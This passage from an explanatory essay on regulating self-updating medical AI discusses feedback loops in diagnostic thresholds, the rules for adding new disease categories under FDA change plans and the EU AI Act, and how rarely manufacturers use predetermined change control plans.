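The plan also has to prevent a feedback loop. If only people the program refers get a definitive test, sick people who score below the threshold are never recorded as sick. If the program then sets each new threshold to catch 93.3 percent of the sick people in its latest records, it will catch only 93.3 percent of 93.3 percent, or 87.1 percent, of all sick people. After another round, it will catch 81.3 percent, while the records still show 93.3 percent. The developer could prevent this by also giving the definitive test to a random sample of people the program clears.

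### Adding a disease

Suppose the program can add categories, as AXIOM does, when its existing ones explain a photograph badly. After a year, it has grouped 300 photographs into a new category and starts showing doctors which patients belong in that category. In the United States, this change would need a new review, like the pneumothorax function. In the European Union, it would need a new conformity assessment, because the program now has a purpose that nobody assessed.

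The exception covers only changes that were part of the original assessment. The AI Act doesn't say how much detail a provider must give about them, so a provider might try writing in its documentation that the program "may add further diseases". But nobody can measure how accurately a program detects an unnamed disease. A test needs a reference standard and a group of patients who have the disease. It also needs a passing score, which depends on what doctors will do with the result, because missing a disease that causes blindness is much worse than missing a harmless variation.

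The new category might come from a dirty lens on the camera that took the 300 photographs rather than from a disease, just as AXIOM's new types came only from a change of colours.

A new category can also make the program worse at its original task. Suppose 200 patients have the original disease and the program used to catch 187 of them. If it moves 20 of those 187 into the new category, it now reports the original disease in only 167 of the 200, or 83.5 percent. That is below the 90 percent the plan requires, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

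The developer could let the program collect unusual photographs without showing the new category to doctors. Specialists could then find out what the patients have in common. If the patients turned out to share a disease, the developer could name it, test the program on it and apply for approval. The program could still discover categories, but people would decide which ones it may use in diagnosis.

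Neither regime's rules separate structural changes from parametric ones. Adding the patient's age as an input gives a model a new variable, yet FDA mentions it as a change a plan may include. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) even lists changes to a model's architecture among the acceptable changes.

But retraining can require a new review even though it only adjusts weights. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again. Under both regimes, the need for a new review depends on whether the developer can describe the change and its tests in advance, and whether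 the system keeps its purpose.

FDA is considering a different approach for devices built on generative AI, such as language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper suggesting a "competency assessment" inspired by the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the proposal. The discussion paper isn't guidance, and the comment period ended on 19 October. Such an assessment could cover many known diseases at once, but examiners couldn't write questions about a disease that a program hasn't yet proposed.

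### How manufacturers use the plans

Few manufacturers use change plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues looked for them among AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, 2026). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of 794 devices (5.4 percent) had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent).

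The figure of about 5 percent is better supported than the higher one, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. Carvalho and colleagues found only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024. The 28 devices include 15 in radiology, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, of which FDA had cleared 22 in 2025, leaving at most 12 for 2024. FDA's records may explain part of the discrepancy, since its database and device summaries disagreed about nine of the 34.

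The planned changes in the radiology devices were mostly retraining, compatibility with more equipment and optimisation of the algorithm, none of which adds a disease to those the device can detect. These changes are also the easiest to specify, so the figures don't show how many manufacturers would want to add diseases if the rules allowed it.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and think there are barriers nobody has yet identified. One barrier may be that a plan takes work to prepare and covers only the changes the manufacturer can foresee.

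The public also learns little about how the plans work in practice. The public summaries of the radiology devices did not mention continuous monitoring or state how far performance could fall before the manufacturer had to retrain the model. Manufacturers may have given FDA these details in confidence, but a hospital that relied on the summaries wouldn't know how large a drop in accuracy would lead to an update.
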